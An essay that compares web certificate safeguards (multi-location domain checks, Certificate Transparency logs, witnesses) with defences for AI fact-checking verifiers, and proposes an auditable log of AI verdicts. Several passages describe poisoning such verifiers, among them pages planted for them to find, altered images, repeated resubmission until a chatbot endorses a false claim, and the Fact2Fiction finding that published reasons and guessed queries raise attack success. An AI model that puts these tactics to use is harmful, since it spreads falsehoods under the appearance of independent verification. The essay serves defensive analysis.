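In 2022 attackers exploited the test that CAs use to confirm that an applicant controls a web address, and obtained a false certificate without stealing anyone's login. In a common version of the test, the CA gives the applicant some text to publish at the address and then fetches it. The CA's request crosses many networks, which route traffic largely by relying on announcements from neighbouring networks. An attacker who controls one network can falsely announce that it leads to the address, receive the CA's request and return the expected text.

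The website of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, loaded some of its code from the servers of another company, Kakao. On 3 February 2022, attackers diverted traffic meant for those servers and obtained a certificate for Kakao's address from the certificate authority ZeroSSL. They then sent KLAYswap's users altered code that redirected the users' transactions. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, in *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web’s security to steal $2 million*, stress that KLAYswap and Kakao had both set up their encryption properly. The attackers had planned the operation months in advance, according to The Record's *KLAYswap crypto users lose funds after BGP hijack* (2022).

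This attack is the closest counterpart to evidence poisoning. ZeroSSL ran a reasonable check and interpreted the result correctly, but the attackers had supplied that result. An AI verifier is in the same position when it searches for evidence and finds a planted page.

Poisoning an AI verifier differs from this attack in two important ways. Kakao could have recognised the false certificate on sight, but many false claims have no equivalent owner to object. Poisoning is also easier to sustain, because a planted page can stay online for months until somebody asks a question that leads the verifier to it, while the attackers kept up their false route for only a few hours.

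### Checking from several places

A false route often reaches only part of the internet, so a CA can repeat its test from several distant locations and refuse to sign if the results disagree. *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020) reports that adding a second location raised the chance of catching a localised hijack from 61% to 84%. With a third location, the chance exceeded 90% for 74% of the 1.8 million domains in the study.

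Adding the second location helps about as much as adding an independent check would. If two independent checks each miss 39% of hijacks, both will miss about 15% (0.39 × 0.39), so together they catch about 85%. Real locations are not perfectly independent, but they are far enough apart that a hijack affecting one often does not affect the other.

Testing from several locations fails when an attack affects all of them. Birge-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some false routes spread widely enough to do this. An attacker can also take over the target's account with the company that registered its web address and change where the address leads. *Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking* describes attackers who passed CAs' tests this way. Testing from other locations would probably give the same false answer, because the address itself would now lead to the attacker.

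Every CA also had to adopt the repair. The Princeton researchers who developed it had demonstrated the attack in 2017, and Let's Encrypt, the world's largest CA, had checked every certificate from several locations since February 2020. This did not protect Kakao, because the attackers could choose a CA that checked from only one location. As long as browsers trusted both kinds of CA equally, a more careful CA could protect its own reputation but could not stop attackers from getting a certificate elsewhere.

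In July 2024 the CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to make the method compulsory, with no votes against (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC067v3*, 2024). The first stage took effect on 15 March 2025, and since 15 September 2025 CAs have had to refuse a certificate if the other locations do not confirm the result, according to *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC) Arrives* (2025). CAs initially had to use at least two remote locations, with further steps during 2026, according to The SSL Store's *An Explainer Guide on Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC)*. Equivalent rules for email certificates have applied since 15 May 2025 (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SMC010*, 2024).

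To allow for ordinary faults, the rules let a limited number of locations fail to confirm the result, but the locations must cover at least two of the regions into which the internet's address system is divided (DigiCert, 2025). In November 2025 DigiCert, another CA, reported that Google's Chrome team wanted to phase out tests by phone, email and post, partly because a CA cannot easily repeat them from other locations, as the new method requires.

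Full enforcement came eight years after the first demonstration, even though the method worked and no member of the forum voted against it. AI verifiers have no comparable forum. An adversary who wants a screenshot of a false verdict can ask every popular chatbot about the claim and publish the answer from whichever one endorses it.

### Whether several AI verifiers would do better than one

The equivalent fix for AI would be to consult several verifiers and accept a claim only if they all agree. How well this would work depends on whether the same attacks fool all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack fools each of three verifiers 40% of the time. If their failures are independent, it fools all three only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

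Now suppose a shared cause, such as a planted page that all three verifiers find, fools them all in 30% of cases. Each verifier still fails 40% of the time overall, so it must fail one time in seven in the remaining 70%. The chance that all three fail is then 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³, or about 30%.

| Rule for accepting a claim | Attack succeeds if failures are independent | Attack succeeds with the shared cause |
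|---|---|---|
| Any one verifier endorses it | 78.4% | 55.9% |
| At least two endorse it | 35.2% | 33.9% |
| All three endorse it | 6.4% | 30.2% |

The top row describes an adversary who can pick the most favourable answer. Majority voting barely improves on the 40% success rate against a single verifier, whether the verifiers' failures are independent or share a cause. Requiring all three to agree helps a great deal if failures are independent but much less if they share a cause. Even with ten verifiers, the success rate would stay at 30% with the shared cause, although it would fall to about 0.01% under independence.

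Agreement can therefore mislead a relying party. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 doubtful claims are true, that the adversary attacks all the false ones, and that each verifier endorses 90% of the true ones independently of the others. If a single verifier endorses 500 claims, of which 180 are true, a claim it endorses has a 0.36 probability of being true. If all three verifiers endorse a claim, a relying party who assumes that they fail independently would raise that probability to about 0.74, but with the shared cause the correct figure is only 0.38. Requiring all three endorsements would also exclude 27% of the true claims, because at least one verifier would fail to endorse them.

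Errors by different verifiers probably have shared causes. Verifiers that search the same index, or different indexes of the same web, can find the same planted page, as the checking agent could in Zhu and colleagues' tests. A single altered image can also fool several models, as the picture of the medicine package did.

But verifiers given the same evidence do not always make the same mistake. In the product tests by Chen and colleagues, planted pages sometimes fooled Gemini 3 Flash but never Claude Sonnet 4.6. Requiring both models to agree would have blocked every attack in that test, but so would using Claude alone. One resistant verifier can be more useful than several vulnerable ones, provided it still accepts true claims.

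Disagreement among AI verifiers is also weaker evidence of an attack than disagreement among the locations from which a CA runs its test. An applicant who really controls a web address will normally pass from every location, so conflicting results suggest an attack or a fault. But verdicts on claims conflict for ordinary reasons, even among professional fact-checkers, so an operator who treated every disagreement as a sign of attack would face constant false alarms.

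The certificate rules require locations in different regions because distance makes it harder for one false route to reach them all. The equivalent for AI verifiers is to use different evidence, not just different brands. One verifier might search the live web, another might consult an archive that predates the rumour, and a third might contact the publication that supposedly broke the story. For images, one might identify the object while another reads only the text. To measure how much protection a combination provides, its operator would have to run the same attacks against every verifier and count how often they all fail together, because this can't be worked out from their separate failure rates.

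## How public logs expose false certificates

Testing an applicant from several places makes a false certificate harder to obtain, but it can't stop an intruder who signs certificates from inside a CA, as happened at DigiNotar. That break-in prompted engineers to add another safeguard, Certificate Transparency (CT). They assumed that CAs will sometimes sign certificates that are false or break the rules, which is called *misissuance*, and designed CT to let outsiders find out.

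CAs enter their certificates in *transparency logs*, which are public records whose keepers cannot alter or remove an entry undetected. *Monitors* search the logs for false certificates. A bank can run its own monitor or use a service that alerts it whenever a certificate for its address appears.

### From the CA to the browser

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) sets out the original design. Anyone may submit a certificate to a log, but usually the CA does so before issuing it. The CA signs a draft, called a precertificate, and sends it to the log. The log's software checks that the signature traces back to a CA on the log's list, which keeps out junk and ties every entry to the CA responsible for it. The software then returns a *signed certificate timestamp* (SCT), which is a promise to include the certificate in the log within a set time, conventionally 24 hours.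 The CA embeds the SCT in the finished certificate, which it gives to the website. The rules treat a false precertificate as seriously as a false certificate, so a CA can't escape blame by saying that it never issued the final version.

Browsers make logging effectively compulsory. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and from three for a longer-lived one, and at least two different organisations must run those logs. If a site's certificate comes with no SCTs, Chrome blocks the page with a full-page warning, according to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*. Apple has its own SCT requirements for Safari. Firefox has required SCTs on desktop since version 135 and on Android since version 145, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*. An attacker who steals a CA's signing key therefore has to log any false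 certificate where the site's owner can see it, or the main browsers will reject it.

This enforcement has gaps. A copy of Chrome that has gone 70 days without a fresh list of accepted logs stops checking for SCTs, because otherwise it might reject certificates that rely on newer logs. Much of the software that uses certificates outside browsers never checks for SCTs. Until recently, CAs could leave a certificate unlogged if no browser would use it. DigiCert reports that Google's rules required CAs to log all their website certificates by 15 June 2026, but those rules bind only the CAs that Chrome trusts.

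### A tree of eight certificates

A log could prove its honesty by letting everyone download all of it repeatedly, but the largest logs run to terabytes. Instead, it uses a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, which lets people check the log with very little data. Here is the tree for a log of eight certificates:

```
                    root
                /          \
          H1-4                 H5-8
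         /    \               /    \
     H1-2      H3-4       H5-6      H7-8
     /  \      /  \       /  \      /  \
    H1  H2    H3  H4     H5  H6    H7  H8
```

The bottom row contains the hash of each certificate, from H1 to H8. The log's software joins each neighbouring pair of hashes and hashes the result, so H1 and H2 produce H1-2. It repeats this on each row until one hash remains, the *root*. Changing a single character in certificate 3 would change H3, H3-4, H1-4 and the root. The log's operator regularly signs the current root and the number of entries, which commits the operator to the log's exact contents.

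Suppose that someone has certificate 3 and the signed root, and wants to know whether the certificate is in the log. The log supplies an *inclusion proof* of three hashes: H4, H1-2 and H5-8. The check then takes four steps:

1. Hash certificate 3 to get H3.
2. Combine H3 with H4 to get H3-4.
3. Combine H1-2 with H3-4 to get H1-4.
4. Combine H1-4 with H5-8 and compare the result with the signed root.

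If the two match, certificate 3 is in the tree. To fake a match, the operator would have to find different data with the same hashes, which isn't practical. The design also adds one prefix before hashing a certificate and another before hashing a pair, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a certificate.

A *consistency proof* shows that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a monitor saved the signed root when the log had six certificates. That root was the hash of H1-4 and H5-6. The log now has eight certificates, and it supplies H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8. The monitor first combines H1-4 with H5-6 and checks that it gets the old root. It then combines H5-6 with H7-8 to get H5-8. Finally, it combines H1-4 with H5-8 and checks that it gets the new root.

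Both roots depend on the same H1-4 and H5-6, so the first six certificates must be the same in both trees. If the operator had replaced certificate 2, H1-4 would be different and no set of hashes could produce both roots. Proving that a log grew from four certificates to eight takes only one hash, H5-8, because the old root was H1-4 itself.

These proofs stay small as the log grows, because doubling the number of certificates adds only one 32-byte hash to an inclusion proof.

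| Certificates in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof, at most | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

A consistency proof for a log of a billion certificates needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes. Anyone with a phone can therefore check that the log still contains a particular certificate, or that the operator has not rewritten the log's history.

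### What the proofs establish

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate authority's statement is in the log, and consistency proofs show that the operator hasn't removed or changed it since. Neither shows that the statement is true. If an intruder at a certificate authority signs a false certificate for Google and logs it, its proofs will be just as valid as those for a genuine certificate. Likewise, a log of AI verdicts could prove that a chatbot had called a rumour true, but not that the chatbot was right.

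Public logs give the owner of an address a chance to object to a false certificate. Laurie and colleagues point out that a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) does not guarantee that a certificate is correct, because the owner may not have read the logs, or the certificate authority may have refused to revoke the certificate. Public logs also keep evidence out of an intruder's reach, and would have kept copies of the false certificates that investigators could not recover from DigiNotar's servers.

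An SCT is weaker than an inclusion proof because it is only the log's promise that the certificate will appear there. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020), a design document, explained that Chrome checked the signature on each SCT but not whether the log had kept its promise. Even if the log keeps its promise, a delay of up to 24 hours can give an attacker most of a day to use a false certificate before any monitor can see it.

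### Two histories from one log

A dishonest log operator can also defeat the proofs by keeping two trees, an attack called a *split view*. Suppose certificate 8 is a false certificate for Google in one tree and a harmless certificate in the other. The operator shows the first tree to the intended victims and the second to Google's monitor. Each tree is consistent with its own past, so every proof checks out in both places, and nobody sees both roots to notice that they differ.

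Laurie and colleagues expected *gossip* to solve this, but left the method to a later document. Browsers, monitors and other users of a log would exchange the signed roots they had received, and two conflicting roots signed by the same operator would prove misconduct. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter proposed three methods in *Gossiping in CT* (2018), but their draft expired that July. In the revised specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling concede that a log can evade the checks with a split view, so it is necessary "to treat each log as a trusted third party". This was a considerable retreat from the original design, which had described logs as untrusted.

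Gossip between browsers is difficult partly because a certificate reveals which site someone visited. As a limited substitute, Chrome checks a small sample of the SCTs that users encounter. Thompson (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, expected most users to make few or no such checks, and said that under the default setting a copy of Chrome can never send more than three reports. Chrome makes no checks for people who have turned off its Safe Browsing protection, according to DeBlasio (2023), in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*. This sampling could catch a log that omitted many certificates for which it had issued SCTs, but it would probably miss an attack on a few selected people.

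Requiring two log operators gives more protection because both would have to hide the same certificate. Under its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google also tests whether logs look the same from every viewpoint. However, an operator who could recognise those tests could respond with a version of the log that omits the false certificate.

*Witnesses* are a more systematic answer. A witness receives a log's latest signed root, checks that it is consistent with the last one the witness signed, and adds its own signature. It doesn't read the certificates, so it needs few resources to run. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends accepting a root only if enough witnesses from a fixed group have signed it.

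The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses would have to cheat for a log to get two conflicting trees accepted. With 15 witnesses and a requirement of eight signatures, the two trees would need 16 signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If 12 signatures were required, at least nine witnesses would have to cheat. If only five were required, a log could show one tree to five witnesses and the other to five more, and get both accepted without any witness cheating.

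Witnesses existed in 2026, but browsers' certificate rules did not yet require them. transparency.dev reports that volunteers host 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses. All come from a single Google team, TrustFabric, so they offer less independence than their number suggests. An earlier network run with the same software mostly covered logs of software releases, including those for Android and the Go programming language, rather than web certificates. According to transparency.dev, TrustFabric has separate witnesses in a staging environment and is still preparing one for production. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* reports that IPng, a network operator, was also still building its production witness in June 2026. Until browsers require witness signatures, people who rely on certificates also have to trust the log operators not to show split views.

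### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Even an honest log exposes a false certificate only if someone notices it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates for the network address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the internet company that uses it. The certificates were in public logs, but nobody alerted Cloudflare until September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first one.

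Cloudflare uses 1.1.1.1 for a service that translates web addresses into network addresses for millions of devices. Someone impersonating it could see which sites people look up and send them to the wrong ones. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that to do this, an attacker would need the private key for one of the certificates, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's list of trusted CAs and an EU trust list included Fina by default, but the lists of Apple, Mozilla, Chrome and Android did not.

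Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack, though it said it wouldn't be able to see some kinds of interception. Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing, that someone had entered the wrong address, and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify that the keys were destroyed. The certificates look like tests, since they also contain names such as test1.hr, most of them unregistered, and at least one lists a fictional company called TEST D.D. as its owner. But Fina signed them with the same keys it used for real customers, so software that trusted Fina would have accepted them.

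Fina revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour of issuing them and another four after roughly three to six weeks. Someone at the company was therefore handling these certificates repeatedly, yet Fina kept issuing new ones. The other three, including one from May 2025, were still valid when the case became public.

Someone raised the matter on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, two people reported it through Cloudflare's security reporting programme, but staff misjudged the priority of both reports. On 3 September, Youfu Zhang (2025) posted *Incident Report* to a Mozilla mailing list, describing the three valid certificates. Cloudflare noticed a mailing-list report that day and declared an incident about an hour later. Microsoft was blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by the next morning, less than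 a day after Cloudflare noticed the report.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice sooner, because it runs certificate logs itself as well as a monitor that alerts its customers. It gives three reasons for its failure:

- Its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- It had not filtered its alerts well enough, and it manages so many names that staff couldn't review them all by hand.
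- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its own domains.

The genuine certificate that Cloudflare presents for 1.1.1.1 came from DigiCert, so a fairly simple filter that flagged certificates from any other CA might have caught Fina's. A more general method is for a company to compare the logs with its own record of the certificates it requested. A similar comparison alerted DigiNotar's staff to the intrusion at their company.

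Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Most software that would connect to 1.1.1.1 does not require SCTs, so the certificates would have worked there even if Fina had never logged them. The discovery therefore depended on a careless CA choosing to log its certificates. An attacker who had stolen Fina's key could have kept the certificates out of the logs.

Zhang's report gave others on the mailing list a reason to search the logs. Within about a day, they had pointed out another apparently false certificate from Fina, for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle. They also found certificates for private network addresses, which no one can own on the public internet, and for names containing spaces, which are invalid. One participant gave up on compiling a complete list. Anyone could have found these errors earlier, but most of them did not affect an organisation that monitored the logs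 and had a reason to complain.

### What monitors can miss

Cloudflare's monitoring missed all 12 certificates, but this was one company's failure with one unusual kind of certificate, so it doesn't show how often monitors in general miss false certificates. Less prepared organisations may well do worse, though many have only a few addresses to watch and would notice a strange certificate at once. Reading the logs is also laborious. Each log may contain different certificates, so a monitor has to read all of them to find every certificate, and it will download many certificates several times.

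*End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Let's Encrypt's older logs were split into databases of 7 to 10 terabytes and cost nearly a million dollars a year to host. Monitors that tried to read a whole log sometimes overloaded it, so operators limited how fast anyone could read. This protected the logs but slowed the discovery of false certificates.

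One of Let's Encrypt's test logs stopped working when its database reached a 16-tebibyte limit, and Aas says that several important logs have missed their deadline for including certificates. A missed deadline is serious because browsers accept the SCT immediately, so the certificate works while monitors still can't see it. In October 2025, another Let's Encrypt log's 30-day success rate for submissions fell to 98.5%, according to *Oak 2026h2 Availability* (Christofferson, 2025). Failed submissions would inconvenience CAs but would not hide any certificate the log had accepted.

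Browser makers can stop accepting a log, as they can a CA. By 30 November 2023, Google had changed the status of DigiCert's Yeti2024 log from "retired" to "rejected". Chrome still counts SCTs that a retired log issued before its retirement, if the certificate also has one from a log in good standing. Chrome ignores SCTs from a rejected log, so rejecting a log too abruptly could break websites whose operators had done nothing wrong. Retiring the log first gives those operators time to replace their certificates.

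Let's Encrypt has since replaced its old logs with a design that costs less to run. The new logs store the tree as fixed files of 256 entries each, which ordinary web servers can copy and deliver without searching a database. They also add a certificate to the tree before returning the SCT, which takes slightly longer but almost eliminates the delay between promising to include a certificate and including it. Chrome allows these logs a delay of at most one minute.

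Monitors that could read only the old log format would not see certificates in the new logs, so Chrome continued to require at least one SCT from an old-style log while monitors caught up. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025, *Discussion*) proposed dropping that rule, saying that many major monitors had told Google they could read the new format. Small monitors that nobody has updated could still miss new certificates without their owners realising it.

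### Certificates that contain their own proof

A more radical redesign would put the inclusion proof in the certificate itself. Under the current system, a CA signs a certificate and then sends it to logs that other organisations run. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reverse this order in *Merkle Tree Certificates*. The CA adds an entry to its own log and signs the tree, and other organisations check the tree and sign it too. The finished certificate contains the entry, its inclusion proof and these signatures. A browser can then check that the entry is in the log, instead of accepting a promise that it will be.

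The immediate reason for the change is signature size. Engineers want to replace today's signatures with ones that a quantum computer could not forge, but the new ones are much larger. One leading type takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a compact signature in use today. A certificate with a CA's signature and two SCTs would need three signatures, or 7,260 bytes. In the new design, one signature can cover a large batch of certificates, and a browser that has already received recent tree hashes may need no signatures during a connection.

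The organisations that co-sign the tree act as witnesses, and some also keep a full copy of the log, called a *mirror*. Each honest co-signer follows only one history, so a CA that wanted to show two would have to split the co-signers into groups. If a browser accepted a signature from any one of three co-signers, the CA could show each co-signer a different tree. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise monitors to compare the trees signed by each trusted co-signer. This check takes little work, and any mismatch would reveal the CA's misconduct.

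Monitors would also have less to download, because each certificate would appear in only one log and every mirror would have the same contents. But CAs could delete entries perhaps six months after they expired, so a new monitor would have less history to search. Entries would contain only a hash of each public key. Site owners could still recognise a key they had not authorised, but researchers looking for weak keys would have to get the keys elsewhere.

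In February 2026, Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* announced that Chrome was testing these certificates on real traffic with Cloudflare, with a conventional certificate as a backup for every connection. Google plans to invite established log operators to help launch public versions in early 2027, and to settle the requirements for other CAs by the third quarter. Chrome's test programme requires signatures from mirrors, according to *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*. Conventional certificates will remain in use alongside the new ones, so the older system's weaknesses won't disappear in 2027.

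The new certificates would prove more reliably that a CA had made a statement in public, but not that the statement was true. Google is exploring a further step in which CAs would publish the evidence that an applicant controlled an address, so that anyone could check it. Monitors could then identify some false certificates without knowing what the owner had authorised. Fina could not have produced valid evidence for 1.1.1.1, because it had no permission to use the address. But the attackers who obtained Kakao's certificate would have left convincing evidence, because the CA's test received the expected answer.

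## What a public log of AI verdicts would have to record

A certificate can go into a transparency log as it is, because it contains everything the certificate authority asserted. An AI verdict leaves out most of what produced it. If a log stored only the claim and the word "true", an auditor could see that a verifier had endorsed a falsehood, but not whether somebody had planted evidence, altered a picture or changed the operator's instructions.

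### A sample entry

An adversary can take down a planted page after the verdict, so the log must record each page's address and a copy of the page as the verifier retrieved it. An altered image looks ordinary to a person, so an auditor needs both the exact file and the model's description of it. Operators change a model's instructions without notice, and in July 2025 the prompts that xAI published lacked a line that Grok was receiving. The log must therefore include the instructions the model was given when it produced the verdict. It must also record the model version, the verdict with its reasons, and the time.

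Suppose a user posts a picture of a laboratory report and asks a verifier whether there is lead in the tap water of Port Ellery, an invented town. The verifier answers that there is. The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Received 09:14:07, answered 09:14:19, 4 March 2027 | Whether pages or instructions changed just before the verdict |
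| Claim as received | "Is there lead in Port Ellery's tap water?" | Whether people later shared the verdict beside a different claim |
| File as received | One image, with its hash and a stored copy | What a person sees in the picture |
| Model's description of the file | "Laboratory report showing lead at 40 micrograms per litre" | An altered image, if a person sees something else |
| Searches | "Port Ellery water lead test" and two others | Whether the verifier looked for evidence against the claim |
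| Evidence as retrieved | Five pages, each with its address, rank, hash and stored copy | Planted evidence |
| Model | Name, version, hash of the model file, settings, random seed | Whether the operator switched models |
| Instructions | Text of prompt 212, in force since 02:50 that day | Changed instructions |
| Verdict and reasons | "True. Three local news sites report the test result." | Which pages decided the verdict |
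| Earlier requests | Six from the same account in 20 minutes, all answered "not enough evidence" | Repeated attempts to get an endorsement |
| Signature | The operator's signature and the entry's place in the log | A forged screenshot, which would match no entry |

If the claim proved false, the auditor might check the pages first. Three pages that had appeared the day before, on sites with no other local news, would suggest that someone had planted them, although a real discovery of lead would also produce new pages. The auditor would then open the image. If it showed a swimming pool's timetable, somebody had altered it to mislead the model. Comparing prompt 212 with prompt 211 would show what the operator had changed at 02:50.

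The count of earlier requests would help expose anyone who resubmits a false claim until it passes, as in the example from Yajima and colleagues. In that case, anyone who looked up the entry would see the six failures beside the one success. An adversary could spread the attempts over many accounts, so auditors would also need a way to search for similarly worded claims.

Other kinds of capture would leave an entry that looks normal. If the operator had trained the model to favour one side, the entry would record the correct model version but not the slant. If a search company had dropped a critical newspaper from its index, the entry would list only the pages that remained. A stored page from the Kalamazoo Beacon, the site that promotes one congressional candidate, would look like local news to an auditor who read only that page.

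A separate record of changes to the model would help auditors a little in checking its training. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, proposes a tamper-evident ledger of events during a model's fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring. A verdict's log entry could link to that ledger, so an auditor could see when the operator had retrained the model and who approved it, though the purpose of the retraining might still be unclear.

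The operator could also leave a verdict out of the log or enter false details. A signed receipt with every answer, like the timestamp that a certificate log returns, would let a user prove an omission, but it would not prove that the details were right. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a receipt comes from the party that may be cheating, so an operator could sign an entry listing prompt 212 when the model received something else.

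### Answers that vary between runs

If an auditor asked the same question again and got a different answer, that would be weak evidence against the logged entry. The web may have changed, and most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Even with the randomness fixed, the way computers round numbers can change one word, which can then change every word after it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that the results of these calculations change with the software used, the number of requests processed together and the order of the additions.

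Saved evidence removes the largest source of variation, the live web, and repeated runs can account for much of the rest. In an invented example, the auditor gives the model the same five pages 100 times, and it endorses the Port Ellery claim 58 times. In another 100 runs without the three suspicious pages, it endorses the claim four times. A difference that large would show that the three pages caused most of the endorsements, even though the auditor could not reproduce any single run.

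Many entries together can also expose a false record. Suppose the logged model, evidence and instructions produce an endorsement in 5% of test runs. One endorsement in the log would be unremarkable, but 40 requests should produce about two. If the log shows 20, and the runs are independent, the chance of getting that many or more is less than one in a trillion, so something is probably missing from the log, such as an extra instruction.

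Solberg offers a stricter remedy, a version of a model that uses only whole numbers and gives exactly the same answer every time. The random seed comes partly from a number that the user supplies, so the operator can't try seeds until it gets the answer it wants. A user could still try one number after another, which is another reason to log every attempt. However, on a standard text, the whole-number version of one model predicted the same next token as the ordinary version only 86.3% of the time. For two other models, scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic stayed within two points of the originals.

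Some methods, such as the one in the 2025 paper *DiFR*, accept small numerical differences and check whether a run was close enough to what the stated model would produce. According to Song, they work only if the checker has the model, its full input text and the random seed. An auditor given access by the operator could use them, but the public could not.

### Private questions

People ask chatbots about their illnesses, neighbours and employers, so a public log of those questions would do more harm than most false verdicts. Logging a plain hash of each question instead of its text would give short questions little protection. Someone who suspects that a colleague asked about a particular disease can write out the likely questions, hash each one and look for a match.

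Adding a long random number to the text before hashing it prevents this, because nobody can guess the number. The user keeps the number with the answer. If they later post the verdict publicly, they can reveal the text and the number so anyone can recompute the hash and find the entry. Readers could then treat a screenshot with no matching entry as unproven. An operator could also delete the stored text at the user's request, and the hash left in the log would not reveal it.

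However, monitors can't search hashes for false endorsements, so someone misled in a private conversation would have to realise it and come forward. Auditors bound by confidentiality could estimate how often such errors occur by reading a random sample of conversations whose users had agreed to it, but they would find few individual cases. Research on private audit records is also at an early stage. The paper on audit trails leaves for future work the use of differential privacy, a way of adding noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person.

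A log could reasonably start with verdicts that are already public, such as Grok's replies on X. These need no secrecy, and they are the easiest to pass off as independent checks when someone has manipulated them. Recording public replies in full, and only hashes of everything else, would cover a large share of the verdicts that spread while exposing few private questions.

### More verdicts than anyone can read

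Storage is manageable for public replies. Wack and Warren's sample implies roughly 8,000 requests to Grok a day. If each entry took 600 kilobytes, including its pages and any image, a year of these requests would fill about 1.75 terabytes. Let's Encrypt's old certificate logs used databases several times that size. An operator with 100 million verdicts a day would need 60 terabytes of storage daily to keep everything, but only 3.2 gigabytes to keep just the hashes.

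Reading the entries is much harder. At ten minutes each, reading 8,000 entries a day would take about 167 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing a random 1% would take far less time but would often miss an attack. If an adversary obtained 50 false endorsements among a month's 240,000 verdicts, the sample would have only about a 40% chance of including one.

Reviewers could instead start with verdicts that attract attention, because laundering a falsehood through a verdict works only if people see the verdict. Community Notes already sorts posts this way. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes four feeds that X offers to AI programs that write notes. The smallest feed contains posts for which several users requested a note. It averaged 428 posts a day in June 2026 and included 24.3% of the posts that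 received a published human-written note. The largest feed had 57 times as many posts and included 73.4% of those that received such a note.

Waiting for requests to accumulate takes time. The typical post was about ten hours old when it appeared in the smallest feed and about three hours old in the largest. A log could likewise run automatic checks on every entry early on and have people review the most widely shared ones.

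### Who would recognise a false verdict

The owner of a web address can object to a false certificate for it, but a claim that an earthquake was artificial has no owner who can object to a false verdict. For some claims, though, there is someone who would immediately know whether the verdict was true, and a log could alert that person.

Publishers could monitor the log for stories falsely attributed to them. When Meta AI attributed an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers to *Le Point*, the magazine could have recognised the error by checking its archive. It could have set up an alert for any verdict that named *Le Point* as a source when the verifier had not retrieved a page from its site. Such an alert would have been easy to build and would have produced few false alarms.

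People and companies named in a claim can often recognise a falsehood too. Sir Sadiq Khan would have known that the story a chatbot endorsed about him was invented. But those named in a claim are less reliable monitors than publishers, because a politician has as much reason to dispute a true but damaging verdict as a false one. Their complaints should therefore start a review, not decide its outcome. Famous people would also receive so many alerts that they might ignore them, as Cloudflare did with its certificate alerts.

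Fact-checkers have no personal stake in most claims, and software could compare new verdicts with their published articles. This would catch a verifier that endorsed a rumour after a fact-checker had refuted it, but not one that endorsed a rumour nobody had refuted yet.

Paid testers could cover some of what remains by submitting claims whose answers they know, including pairs that differ only in the person named. They would be well placed to notice a change in the operator's instructions, because it affects many answers, but they would probably never ask about the one subject on which an adversary had planted pages. For general claims about science, history or distant events, the log would depend on an expert or amateur happening to look, as the discovery of Fina's false certificates did.

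### Openness against security

Anything in the log that helps an auditor understand a verdict can also help an adversary plan the next attack. In the Fact2Fiction experiment, He and colleagues raised their attack's success rate by up to 12.4 percentage points by using the checker's published reasons to choose targets.

That maximum comes from one checker, InFact, when the attacker could plant only about eight documents per claim. The researchers also measured how much the attack gained by guessing the checker's search queries and adding them to the planted documents. Their results give these differences in percentage points:

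| Documents planted | Gain from reasons, DEFAME | Gain from reasons, InFact | Gain from guessed queries, DEFAME | Gain from guessed queries, InFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.8 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 2% | 8.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| 4% | 4.9 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 12.8 |
| 8% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 12.1 |

The columns for reasons cover only the use of those reasons to choose targets. Fact2Fiction also uses the reasons to tailor what the documents say, which added another 1.5 to 6.6 points.

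For an attacker with many documents, the search queries were more useful than knowing which parts to target. Chatbots usually show users their reasons but not every query, so an adversary would learn little from reasons published in a log that they couldn't learn by asking the chatbot. Publishing the exact queries would save them from guessing, though nobody has measured how much better real queries would work than guessed ones.

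Hiding the verifiers' reasons would not make the verifiers safe. An attacker who ignored the reasons when choosing targets still flipped a third of InFact's verdicts. Hiding them would also take away honest readers' best means of noticing a mistake.

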